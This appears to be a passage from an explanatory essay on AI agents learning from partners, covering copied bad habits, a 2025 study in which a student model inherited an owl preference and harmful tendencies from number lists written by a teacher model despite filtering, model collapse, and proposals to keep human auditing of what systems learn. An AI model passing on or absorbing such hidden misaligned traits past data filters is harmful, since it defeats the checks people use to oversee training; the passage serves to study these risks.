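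None of these methods lets an AI both freely choose its activity and interact with a partner that responds, so they cannot show what an AI would gain from playing as children do. It is also unclear how much children and animals gain from play.

### Taking on a partner's faults

An agent that learns good habits from its partners can also learn bad ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent kept following a wrong route after the expert left, and Wynn and colleagues' newcomers copied long-winded habits that made their answers worse. In both cases, an observer could at least have seen what was wrong with the partner's behaviour.

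Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI models can also pass on traits through data that show no sign of them. They told one model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. When the researchers instead trained the first model to behave badly, the second sometimes gave harmful answers, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists.

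The effect appeared only when the two AI models had the same or a very similar starting point, so it is not evidence that an AI could pick up hidden faults from people in this way. But developers often train AI models on the output of closely related models, and in a community of nearly identical agents this could happen constantly. The community could also become less varied. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that AI models trained repeatedly on their own output lose more of the rare cases each time.

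By the age of five, many children trust a familiar teacher less after she has made mistakes, which gives them some protection against bad teachers. Dupoux and colleagues say that current AI systems cannot similarly discount unreliable sources of training data, because people select the data for them. If developers let a system choose its own sources before it can judge them, they will remove the safeguard of human selection without replacing it. Dupoux and colleagues recognise this conflict between adaptability and control, and suggest that people should be able to audit the controller and intervene in it.

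Choosing good partners would help, but it may not be enough. Viteri thinks AI researchers should act as good parents and expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise. Byrnes replies that some people grow up callous in loving families, so a good upbringing does not guarantee good values even in humans.

Developers could limit what partners can change. A robot in a care home could learn from the residents which part of the floor to avoid, without also learning how honest to be. The experiment with lists of numbers suggests that this separation may fail if the learning changes the robot's network, because training can affect traits that seem unrelated to the data. Recording local customs in written notes, as the newcomers in NormGym did, would be safer because staff could read and correct them.
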